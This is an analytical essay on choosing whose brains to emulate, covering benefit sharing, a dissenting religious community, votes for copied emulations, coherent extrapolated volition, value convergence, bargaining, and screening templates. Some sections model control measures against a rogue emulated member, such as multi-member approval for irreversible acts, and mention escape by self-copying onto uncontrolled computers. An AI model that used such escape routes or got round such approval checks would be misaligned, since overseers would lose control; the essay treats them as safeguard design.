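A share of the benefits is easier to provide because the benefits could be so large. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everybody should at least have access to a "fantastically good life". They see a somewhat weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. For eight billion people, that comes to about 0.0008% of the total, though each share would probably still include many thousands of stars. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), they had already explained that such shares could be a good compromise because some digital minds might be far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. They estimate that if such minds got 99.99% of everything and humans got 0.01%, humans might still be more than 90% as satisfied as if they had it all.

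But thousands of stars wouldn't compensate somebody who had lost the life she wanted to lead on Earth.

### A community that wants no part in it

Imagine a religious community of eighty million people, about 1% of humanity. Its members believe that a fatal scan is suicide and that an emulation is only a talking image of a dead person. The organisers of a 500-member panel reserve five seats for them.

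Suppose the devout members of a religious community refuse to be scanned, so the organisers fill its seats with people who grew up there but no longer share its beliefs. The panel would meet its quota, but nobody on it would hold the belief that made it important to include the community. If one devout man did agree, his neighbours would say he had died and a machine was using his name.

The project could instead seat five living members alongside the emulations. This would be better, but the majority could still outvote them. Emulations running at five times human speed could also talk for forty hours during the eight hours their living colleagues slept.

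Most of the community would probably prefer a guarantee that nobody could scan a member without consent, even after death. The guarantee would also let members see a doctor or go to court without having to deal with an emulation, and let the community keep its land and schools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a similar protection, a ban on simulating any living person without their consent.

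Giving everyone a vote on everything could make the people affected by a decision less secure. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, but on which a million others with nothing at stake can also vote. Goodin answers that the million would vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote out of prejudice, or because they dislike how their neighbours live.

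Goodin's answer fails even on its own assumption. If a million outsiders voted by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides would typically be about a thousand votes, so the thousand affected people would lose about 16% of the time even if they all voted together. If just 50.1% of the outsiders leaned against them, they would usually lose. A community shouldn't have to risk being outvoted on whether somebody may scan its dead.

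The community's members have a strong claim not to take part in emulation but a much weaker claim to stop everyone else. Their children must be free to leave, and the emulations couldn't exempt the community from a ban on building AI that might kill everyone. Estlund would probably count the community's refusal to recognise emulated rulers as a reasonable objection, so even this ban would need a justification its members could accept. It might help if human inspectors enforced the ban.

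Someone would also have to protect the guarantee. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could quickly outgrow the others and leave them powerless. They describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce agreements permanently, and suggest that exact copies of a committed mind could defend minority rights. The community's freedom would then depend on the kind of mind it rejects. It would be safer if several human governments controlled part of the emulations' hardware, at least while they were still strong enough to. Even an imperfect guarantee would give the community more of what it wants than five seats.

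### Votes for people who can be copied

For people who do want a vote, copying emulations could make that vote worthless. In a country with five million voters, anyone who could afford to run six million copies of herself would win every election. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), the rule also assumes that we can count persons. If an AI system can copy itself at will and merge with its copies, there may be no clear answer to how many persons it contains.

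In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes allotting one vote per biological original. A person who uploads destructively passes their vote to the upload. If the upload then makes copies, they all share that vote, under rules that they or society would have to work out. If the scan leaves the original alive, the original shares the vote too. This works even when copies merge, because merging two copies that share a vote still leaves one vote.

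Dearnaley argues that few people would upload if it made them second-class citizens, so a society must either effectively forbid uploading or give uploads something close to human rights. He also thinks a high-tech society can't safely have an oppressed class, because even a few angry people with technical skills could do enormous damage. One reader replied that operators could power down troublesome uploads. That is a good objection to the sabotage argument, but it also shows why uploads would need rights, since people whom somebody else can switch off particularly need political protection.

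A bigger problem is that Dearnaley would have copies share one unit of moral worth as well as one vote. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If they are right, torturing a thousand copies is far worse than torturing one, but Dearnaley's rule would count them as equal. The rule makes much more sense if it applies only to votes.

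Shulman and Bostrom defend making copies share votes by asking what we would do if ordinary humans could duplicate themselves. They expect countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, countries could make people share their voting power with the copies they created. They also propose that beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. These ideas are compatible because two people can matter equally without having equal political power.

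The rule looks less fair when copies have lived apart for a long time. Suppose a surgeon named Amina is scanned at forty and operators start two copies. One runs a hospital in the capital and the other teaches music in a village. Thirty years later they have different friends and different politics, and haven't spoken for a decade. When they disagree about a tax on computing, each has only half a vote, while identical twins who disagreed would each have a full vote. Each Amina must obey the law separately, and a court would punish only the one who broke it, so each has a good claim to a full vote under the all-subjected principle.

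Theories of personal identity don't settle the matter. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes a writer named Cerullo, who argues that a person's identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. On this view, both Aminas could say they are the woman who once had a whole vote, but so could a million copies started yesterday.

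In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among emulations, one contributor proposed giving copies the vote after a waiting period, much as children wait until they are 18. Others replied that somebody could design copies that never diverged, and that any test of divergence would be easy to cheat. A government that required copies to vote differently from their originals might as well choose the policies itself. The waiting period would also have to run on calendar time, because an emulation could gain thirty years of experience in six calendar years at five times human speed, or in eleven days at a thousand times.

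Even a long waiting period isn't enough if emulations don't die. If every voter could add one more voter every 18 years, a single original would have 1,024 votes after 180 years. A country that wanted to be fair to the two Aminas would therefore need to cap the votes that can come from one original. Even with a cap of two, the richest 10% of people would have about 18% of the votes if only they could afford to be copied. If everyone except the religious community made a copy, the community's share of the vote would fall from 1% to about 0.5% because its members followed their faith.

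Dearnaley's strict rule is therefore the better starting point, even though it is unfair to the Aminas. The country could relax it once anyone who wanted a copy could afford one, as long as people who refused to be copied got extra votes to compensate. Until then, the Aminas would still need rights that don't depend on their share of a vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. A right not to be deleted carries much less of that risk than a million new votes.

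## Would it matter whose values were emulated if people came to agree after enough reflection?

Most disputes over whose brain to emulate would matter much less if any reasonable person who learned all the relevant facts, heard every argument and thought for long enough would reach the same view of what a good future contains. A project could then emulate five people, or even one, give them a few centuries to think, and get the answer that all of humanity would have given. A minority with nobody in the group would lose very little, because the group would eventually reach the minority's considered view.

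*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, takes this reasoning to its limit. If reflection reliably gave people the right values and the motivation to act on them, even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about an excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't believe reflection does this, but they found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believe it does.

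Emulation makes the idea more tempting because the emulations could actually do the thinking. At five times human speed, they could do a century of reflection in twenty years. But they would have to want to reflect, act on their conclusions even if they disliked them, and avoid doing anything irreversible in the meantime. A cruel person who would become kind after ninety years of reflection could do a lot of damage in the first two. So a project would still need to check its templates' characters, even if everyone's values would eventually converge.

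### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. The proposal is usually called CEV.

Yudkowsky explains "volition" with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wanted to help Fred would think about what he would choose if he knew that. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part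 of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

The AI would have to track three ways such a prediction can go wrong. *Spread* means that Fred's future wishes are unpredictable. *Muddle* means that they contradict one another, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

CEV would weigh how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but it shouldn't fill our lives with it. Yudkowsky was already revising these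 rules as he wrote, and he meant CEV only as a starting point. One of the AI's first tasks would be to find out whether people would, on reflection, prefer a different process, and to replace itself if they would.

He also says the AI should stop safely rather than force an answer if people's extrapolated wishes don't agree on anything. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no.

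*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes a weaker claim about how much people would agree on. Nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should therefore prevent the first outcome and not intervene over pizza toppings. Arbital also warns that CEV is far too difficult for a first attempt at a very advanced AI.

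Under CEV, an AI predicts what people would conclude after reflection, and nobody has to hold power while reflecting. Emulated people would do the reflecting themselves, report their conclusions, and perhaps claim that everyone else would eventually agree. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to distrust such a claim. He thinks that people who want to help a friend shouldn't look further ahead than the friend would readily accept, because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's volition while that person protests. Emulations would have the same human failings. If five of them told a farmer in Peru that she would agree with them after a thousand years of thought, she could reasonably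 reply that she had heard their argument and still disagreed.

### Why Yudkowsky starts from everyone

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose values the process starts from. For CEV, it is everyone now alive. One reason to include everyone is that the programmers could be badly wrong about morality without knowing it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence with their own values, including a taste for glorious death in battle. Our descendants may find some of our values as strange as we find that one. Yudkowsky also calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who have done nothing to deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

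Another reason is to avoid a fight over the starting point, since a project that starts from the people it favours gives every other group a motive to finish first. Yudkowsky imagines a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would refuse. He would never agree to include only Muslims either, but he might agree to rely on a wiser version of himself or to include the whole world. If that is the best advice they can give him, they should follow it too, because he would advise them to do the same.

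People can agree on a method more easily than on an answer. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed his own figure into an AI, and neither would want a figure halfway between. But both could accept an AI that weighed the evidence, since each would expect the evidence to prove him right.

Yudkowsky also wants to keep humanity in charge of its own future. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would match their extrapolated wishes more closely, until they could simply vote. They would never have handed their future to an outside god. This reason holds even if everyone's values converge. If five emulations correctly predicted what humanity would choose in a thousand years and imposed it today, humanity still would not have chosen it.

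One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why the AI shouldn't start from the wisest people. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need a standard of wisdom, and that programmers who wrote in their own standard would be "taking over the world by proxy". If even the best people aren't good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate their values too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone's.

The choice to include only living people is partly political. Arbital leaves out animals and the dead because they can't protest or withdraw their support, and because living people's extrapolated wishes could still protect them. Small children and remote tribes who have never heard of AI are equally powerless, but they are included because it would be wrong to ignore people who will have to live in the resulting future. One commenter doubted that equal weights would keep the peace, because they would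 take away most of the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are among the people best placed to stop a project or start a rival one. That is probably true, but weighting people's values by their power would keep the peace by rewarding whoever had already grabbed the most power.

Including everyone also means including people who may stay nasty however much they reflect. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of people might turn out to be "nice" after extrapolation. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since this wouldn't hurt the voters themselves. He considers this a real possibility but wouldn't adjust the process to rule it out, because that would again put the programmers in charge. They could only refuse to run it. They might then try again, at most three times in all, and he suggests that one such attempt could start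 from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, which would be a large but vetted group.

Arbital proposes a more detailed safeguard. The AI would extrapolate the values of the people who contributed to the project and use the result to decide a single yes-or-no vote on everyone else's extrapolated values. If the vote was no, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's minds that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. This would overrule some people, but the excluded part of anyone who complained would happily treat others the same way. If the vote was still no, the AI would shut down.

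### The argument for starting from a chosen few

In *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Phlebas (2011) argues for starting from a small group of distinguished people. Phlebas suggests Nobel laureates, excluding Peace Prize winners to keep the choice politically neutral. Phlebas admits that "everyone" is the most natural base, but says laureates are the group that first comes to mind and so would seem less arbitrary than most.

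Part of the argument is practical. The AI might need detailed recordings of more than seven billion brains, including those of people who refused. If the attempt then failed, the project would have disrupted the whole world for nothing, and few people would agree to a second try. A failed attempt with laureates would waste only money and some of the laureates' time. Similar people also have fewer conflicting goals, so the process is more likely to produce an answer.

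Phlebas also expects a better answer from laureates than from humanity as a whole. Dedicating a life to science suggests a decent character, and laureates seem less likely to end up approving of cruelty. They might also preserve refined values, such as joy in understanding the real world, that the process could lose among the simpler wishes of billions of people. Without those values, humanity might get a future of bland, permanent bliss. Phlebas recognises the danger that a single person or ideology might come to dominate a small group.

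Phlebas argues that the unfairness of leaving people out of the first stage hardly matters compared with the joy and suffering at stake, and that the chosen few might decide to include everyone later. Phlebas reads the al-Qaeda example as a *veil of ignorance* argument, in which we must pick a rule without knowing which group we belong to, and replies that there is no such veil. Phlebas would want al-Qaeda's programmers to start from all of humanity, because their own choice of people would be worse. But Phlebas thinks laureates would be better than humanity as a whole, and sees no reason to ignore that judgement.

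Phlebas's other main claim is that a well-built process for a few people might represent humanity more accurately than a badly built process for everyone. This is possible, but it depends on how much harder the process for everyone is to build well, and nobody has tried either one.

Commenters first objected to the choice of laureates. One pointed out that great scientists aren't known for being especially good people, and that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which CEV already adds by using what people would think if they were smarter. This objection is weaker for emulation, since a faithful copy would be no smarter than the person copied.

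Another commenter thought a lottery would solve most of the practical problems without favouring anyone, and worried that relying on people with similar backgrounds, ideologies and ways of thinking, and unusually large egos, might be bad for everyone left out. If the process is good enough to pick out only the laureates' altruistic wishes, it can probably cope with a more varied group, and if it isn't, their selfish wishes endanger everyone else.

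In the longest exchange, which was about "jerks", one commenter didn't want the values of psychopaths or suicidal fanatics to have any influence over the future. Another replied that one person's fanatic is another's hero, and that such people might want much the same things as everyone else if they understood more. The first called this mere hope. He added that excluding dangerous people wouldn't mean ignoring their welfare, because the people who were included might care about them.

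The most damaging reply to Phlebas's case was about rival projects. If each team starts from its own favourite group, each has more reason to race the others, and as in the prisoner's dilemma, they all end up worse off. Phlebas agreed that this favoured including everyone if rival projects were likely. The commenter answered that several teams were already working on artificial general intelligence then, and there are far more now.

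Phlebas is right that nobody can avoid making judgements, and that al-Qaeda's favourites would be a worse choice than laureates. But al-Qaeda's programmers would be just as sure of the opposite, so telling every team to trust its own judgement wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Phlebas's practical argument also applies to emulation, because a project can't put eight billion people through a fatal scan. But it shows only that the group must be smaller than humanity, and a lottery could also select such a group.

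The advantage of choosing similar people is also smaller than it seems. If five AI researchers agreed after a century of thought, they might have discovered what everyone would want, or they might have started with such similar views that they had little to disagree about.

### Which disagreements would survive?

Reflection would remove some disagreements. Forethought points out that two people may argue over whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle that. Other disputes depend on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once shown them. Yudkowsky adds that reflection would remove hatreds people would rather not have. He also expects the mutual hatred of Indians and Pakistanis to cancel out, since each side opposes what the other wants, while people's goodwill adds up. For disagreements like these, a few honest and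 well-informed emulations could do nearly as well as a large panel.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave a reason to think that other disagreements would remain. His view, called *value pluralism*, is that several basic values, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, conflict and that no common scale ranks them. A judge who knows every fact about a case may still have to choose between mercy for the offender and justice for the victim, and will lose something important either way. Two people could therefore agree on the facts and on what matters, yet strike different balances without either being mistaken.

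Pluralism is a claim about values, so it could be true even if everyone happened to agree. It also applies within a single mind. An emulation torn between justice and mercy might settle on justice in one run and mercy in another. Berlin's view undermines a common reason for expecting people to agree, which is that every moral question has one right answer that clear thinking will find. It doesn't prove that people will always disagree.

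In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls explained why people go on disagreeing by describing the *burdens of judgment*: evidence is complex, important concepts are vague, and people weigh considerations differently, partly because they have lived different lives. He concluded that we should expect lasting disagreement about religion and the good life when free people reason well, and that it needn't be a sign of stupidity or bad faith.

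More knowledge and time would ease some of these burdens, especially those that come from complex evidence. Growing up together for longer might reduce the differences that come from people's separate experiences. But it might produce agreement by making people forget experiences that had taught them something. If a former prisoner and a former judge spent two hundred years in the same small group, they might agree about punishment because they had both forgotten what prison was like.

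Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, uses one of Yudkowsky's arguments to question the hope of agreement. Yudkowsky and his followers warn that if a powerful AI pursued values even slightly different from ours, the result could be worthless to us. Their standard example is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. But other people's values also differ slightly from ours, so another human with the same power might be nearly as frightening. The usual reply is that people would agree after reflection, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Carlsmith is exploring this bleak view and doesn't necessarily hold it. Cole Wyeth, who advocates emulating people chosen for philosophical competence, goes further and denies that there are shared "human values" at all.

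One of Carlsmith's readers objected that the argument would also make ordinary population growth a threat, because every new baby has values of its own. Another answered that people's concerns overlap a great deal in ordinary life, where almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the air. The worry is about what people would do if they could rearrange whole galaxies. Emulation could give a person that power, so agreement between neighbours is weak evidence about how their emulations would get on.

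Forethought explains why present agreement may not last. People with very different ideals all want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might want minds to feel only undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want would see little good in such a mind, because it would have hardly any wants to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever direction each takes, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction puts them far apart.

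They then consider whether morality could bring people back into agreement. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, people might well discover them. But the truth could be so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, only people's own preferences guide their reflection, and their conclusions could differ on too many details. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them.

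Others may not care what their wiser selves would say. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present. After years of ethical reflection, the buyer might conclude that the partner's interests deserve no more weight than a stranger's, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. Wealth doesn't seem to make people much more altruistic either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

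The convergence argument for emulating only a small group has another problem. If moral truth would lead all careful thinkers to agree, it may lead AIs to the same conclusions, and then emulations lose much of their advantage over AI, which was that they would start with human values. The argument works best if humans converge with one another but AIs don't converge with humans. Forethought considers this one of the less plausible possibilities, because the preferences that humans share seem too vague to lead them all to exactly the same conclusions.

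Researchers could test some of this by rerunning individuals, much as they could rerun a panel. They could give ten copies of one person different books and companions, then compare their values after a century of subjective time. If the copies disagreed, a Buddhist monk and a Texan oil executive would be unlikely to agree. If the copies agreed, the researchers could try the monk and the executive next. But they would have to keep the groups apart, since people who talk every day may agree for reasons unrelated to being right. The test would also take twenty years, so a project that needed templates within a year or two couldn't wait for the result.

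A project would therefore have to choose without knowing whether values converge. If they do, a large panel should reach the same values as a small group, and the project will have wasted some hardware. If they don't, choosing a small group could permanently sacrifice most of what other people care about. This favours the larger panel, unless its size makes it much more dangerous in some other way.

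### Trading instead of agreeing

A good future may not require everyone to agree. Forethought thinks the most likely route to one is for some people to reach the right values and then bargain with the rest. Suppose most people want comfortable, fairly familiar lives, while a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds and improving it is cheap, a minority that cares a lot could pay for better treatment.

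Trade only works here if somebody with the right values has something to trade with. Forethought therefore lists concentrated power as an obstacle, because the fewer people hold power, the more likely it is that none of them has the right values. This is a reason to include more people even if nobody knows in advance which view is right.

Suppose 2% of people would, after reflection, come to the right view and act on it. A random draw can miss a rare view, just as it can miss a small group. A panel of five has about a 10% chance of including someone from the 2%, while a panel of 500 is almost certain to. The next table assumes that the members divide the universe's resources equally, and it shows the result as a share of the best possible future. The 80% for a successful trade is an invented figure.

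| | 5 people | 500 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that someone has the right view | 10% | 99.996% |
| Average share of resources held by such people | 2% | 2% |
| Average result if nobody trades | 2% | 2% |
| Average result if anyone with the right view can trade up to 80% | 8% | 80% |

Without trade, the larger panel does no better on average. In a group of five, the right view is usually absent, but when one member holds it, that member controls a fifth of everything. In a group of 500, about ten people hold it and together control a fiftieth. The larger panel is less risky, but it does better on average only because trade lets people with a small share achieve much more than their share suggests.

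Even a panel of 500 people would probably miss a very rare view. Forethought allows for the possibility that only one person in a million would reach the right view and act on it. A random panel of 500 would have about a 0.05% chance of including such a person, and a panel would need about three million members for a 95% chance. If the right view is that rare, it would be better to leave billions of people with some resources of their own than to enlarge the panel.

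The panel's decision rules also affect whether its members can trade. Under simple majority rule, the ten members with the right view would have no galaxies to exchange. They could offer their votes on other questions, but only if the majority needed those votes. A panel would benefit from its size only if it gave each member control over a share of the resources or protected some choices from the majority.

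Some people would gain little from trading with each other, even if their values are similar. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both want to devote the universe to worship but believe in different gods. They have more in common with each other than with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, but each would find it easier to trade with Claudia because she wants different things. The same problem arises between people who want to fill every galaxy with happy minds but disagree about what makes a mind happy. Each side would need all the same matter and energy, so a compromise might be worth little to either.

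Others will refuse to trade on principle. Someone who thinks it monstrous to enslave conscious beings may not accept slavery in one galaxy in return for freedom in a thousand. A devout man may feel the same about letting anyone copy his dead mother. An observer might admire such a refusal if it protects something important, but it still rules out the kind of deal that makes a large panel valuable.

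Threats could do more harm than refusals. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would rather never have dealt with her. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out just a few such threats might cancel most of the good in the future. People with decent values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they have to people like Alice.

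In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how badly this could go. Suppose the members of a panel agree that if their negotiations fail, one of them, chosen at random, will decide everything. Suppose also that 1% of them would sincerely enjoy creating a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. Even if the other members all agree about what is good, they face a 99% chance of a future worth 1 and a 1% chance of a future worth −100 if the talks fail, which averages −0.01. They would do slightly better to give the 1% everything in return for being left unharmed. A large random panel is as sure to include a few such people as it is to include people with a valuable minority view.

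Before bargaining starts, the panel would therefore need to settle what happens if talks fail. It could rule, for example, that every member keeps an equal share of the resources and that nobody may use theirs to torture anyone. Forbidding threats in general would be harder. Forethought is not sure that groups with very different values would all accept a legal system that reliably forbade them, or that such a system would last.

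## How much representativeness does screening for trustworthiness cost?

A large random panel will almost certainly include someone who would abuse great power. A project can screen candidates to keep such people out, but any screen also excludes harmless people, and probably more of them from some groups than from others. Simple arithmetic can be used to roughly estimate how much safer a screen might make the panel, and how much less representative of the public.

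### Five templates or a hundred

Suppose 2% of adults would do something terrible if they had an emulation's power. This figure and the others in this model are invented because nobody knows the real ones. A project that picks five templates at random has about a 10% chance of including at least one dangerous person, and the chance rises to 87% if it picks 100.

Suppose the project screens everyone first, and the screen catches 80% of dangerous people and passes 90% of the rest. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, the screen passes 4 of them and 882 of the other 980, so about 0.45% of those who pass are dangerous. The chance of including at least one dangerous person falls to about 2% for a group of five and 36% for a panel of 100.

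The screen therefore cuts the small group's chance of including a dangerous person by a factor of more than four, but the panel's by a factor of less than three. The screen would have to catch 99% of dangerous people to make the panel as safe as the screened group of five. It is uncertain how well any test predicts integrity under great power. If the screen caught only half of the dangerous people, the panel would have a 68% chance of including one.

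The result also depends on who applies. Turchin worried that an offer of immortality and global power would attract the wrong people. If 10% of volunteers are dangerous instead of 2%, then 2.4% of those who pass the original screen will be dangerous, which is slightly worse than picking people at random from the public with no screen. Inviting people by lottery would help, although those who agree to a fatal scan may be unusual too.

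### One dangerous member or a dangerous majority

These figures matter most if one member can do lasting harm alone, for example by copying herself onto computers that the project doesn't control. The project could make this harder by requiring several members to approve any action that might be irreversible. The table shows the chance that a group includes enough dangerous members to approve such an action on their own.

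| Approval needed | 5 people, no screen | 5 people, screened | 100 people, no screen | 100 people, screened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one member | 10% | 2% | 87% | 36% |
| Any three members | 0.008% | 0.0001% | 32% | 1% |
| A majority | 0.008% | 0.0001% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

For the panel of 100, requiring three members' approval reduces the risk from 87% to 32% without screening anyone out. Screening alone reduces it to 36%. With both, the risk is about 1%, lower than for a screened group of five whose members can each act alone.

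The three approvals would have to come from three different templates, or a dangerous member could get two of the approvals from her own copies. A member could also do some kinds of harm without approval, such as lying to her colleagues or leaking a secret, and a larger panel is more likely to include someone who would. If approval had to be unanimous, one dangerous member could block everything until the others gave her what she wanted.

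If a group needs a majority to act, dangerous members who act independently pose little risk, whether or not the group was screened. In an unscreened group of five, three or more members would be dangerous about once in 13,000 draws. The main danger is then a fault that many members share, such as a scanning error, a profession's blind spot or a bias in the screening.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the screen favours people with a serious blind spot so strongly that 70% of those who pass have it. If it does, people with the blind spot will form a majority in 84% of groups of five and in practically every panel of 100. The overall risk of such a majority is therefore slightly higher for the panel, at about 5%, than for the small group, at about 4%. The small group's risk is more than 500 times its risk from independently dangerous members.

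A larger panel does help if most people who pass the screen don't have the blind spot. If 40% of them have it, people with the blind spot will form a majority in 32% of groups of five but in only about 2% of panels of 100. A screen can therefore do the most damage when it turns a minority outlook into a majority one. If 45% of the public share an outlook and 90% of them pass, while only 60% of everyone else passes, people with that outlook will make up 55% of those who pass.

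Some screens might reduce one danger and increase another. Feygin and colleagues want candidates who are averse to conflict. They are probably less likely to attack anyone, but may also be less likely to object when the rest of the group is about to make a terrible mistake.

### The harmless people a screen turns away

In the original model, the screen rejects 114 of the 1,000 candidates, and 98 of those 114 are harmless. Those 98 probably wouldn't come evenly from every part of the population, so rejecting them could make the panel noticeably less representative.

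Suppose a group makes up 30% of the population, and so 300 of 1,000 candidates. If 60% of its members pass the screen, compared with 90% of everyone else, then 180 of them pass along with 630 others, and the group's share falls to 22%. In general, a screen multiplies the ratio of group members to everyone else by the ratio of their pass rates, so here 30 to 70 becomes 20 to 70. The effect compounds over several stages. Feygin and colleagues propose a three-stage procedure, and if the gap were this large at each stage, the group's share would fall to 11%.

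Unequal pass rates don't prove that a screen is unfair. Men commit far more violent crime than women, so an accurate test for violence should reject more men. But a group might also do badly because its members aren't used to personality questionnaires, or because they have good reason to distrust officials who ask personal questions. Under guidelines that US government agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. In this example the ratio is two-thirds. An emulation project could publish its pass rates for each group, so that outsiders could ask for an explanation.

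A quota would restore the group's numbers but not the range of views inside it. The project could reserve 30 of its 100 seats for the group and fill them with members who passed the screen. Suppose half of the group is devout, and 40% of the devout members pass compared with 80% of the others. The overall pass rate is the same 60%, but only a third of those who pass are devout. About 10 of the 30 reserved seats would go to devout people, compared with 15 in a fair sample and about 7 without the quota.

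Anyone who checked the panel's membership against a census would find nothing wrong. The project could add a quota for devoutness, but the devout people who passed the screening might differ from those who failed, for instance by being unusually comfortable with secular psychologists.

### What choosing philosophers would do

Advocates of selecting templates for philosophical competence have faced the objection that their group would include too many atheists. In an online survey completed by 1,785 academic philosophers in late 2020, about 19% accepted or leaned towards theism, 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 14% gave some other answer. By contrast, *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020.

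This comparison is rough because many people identify with a religion without believing in God, or believe in God without identifying with a religion. Also, about two-thirds of the world's religiously unaffiliated people live in China, while more than half of the philosophers worked in the United States.

Belief in God in the countries where many of the philosophers live gives a fairer comparison. Pew Research Center's *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it’s necessary* reports that 78% of adults in the United States and 57% in the United Kingdom believe in God. If the philosophers had all come from a population like the American one, non-believers would have been about 15 times as likely as believers to end up in the survey. Even if everyone who gave some other answer counts as a believer, the ratio is about seven. In the example of the group whose share fell from 30%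 to 22%, the ratio was only one and a half.

A gap this large would have a big effect on the makeup of a small group. Five philosophers picked at random from the survey would have a 35% chance of including no theists and about a 5% chance of having a theist majority. Five American adults picked at random would have about a 93% chance of having a majority of believers.

The philosophers were unusual in other ways too. About 45% thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, and only about a fifth were women. Asked what happens to someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation, 54% said the person dies and 28% said the person survives. A destructive scan would therefore screen the group further, because volunteers would come disproportionately from the 28%.

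A project could easily find enough theists to fill a quota. The survey alone included 335, and a panel of 100 that matched the American public would need only 78. But their mix of religions might be unrepresentative. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) surveyed 139 philosophers of religion, of whom 80 were Christian, four were Jewish and one was Muslim. She recruited them through a philosophy mailing list and blogs, and most worked in the United States or Britain, so they don't represent the world's religious thinkers. A project that advertised in the same places could fill its quota of believers almost entirely with Christians, even though Muslims make up 25.6% of the world's population and Hindus 14.9%, according to Hackett and colleagues.

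### Does the skill cause the view?

A project that insists on more believers may have to accept somewhat less philosophical skill if that skill leads people to give up religion. If skill merely tends to accompany atheism, the project can choose equally skilled believers.

In *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures*, Byrd, Stich and Sytsma (2025) gave more than 70,000 people puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who solved more of the puzzles tended to be less religious, but in the largest study their scores explained only about 1% of the variation in religiosity.

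In the last of the four studies, which included about 5,000 people, each extra correct answer was associated with about 33% higher odds of having left a childhood religion. When Byrd and colleagues excluded the people who had left, they no longer found a clear link between scores and religiosity. This suggests that lifelong non-believers are about as reflective as believers. Byrd and colleagues also cite experiments in which encouraging people to reflect made some non-believers more open to believing in God.

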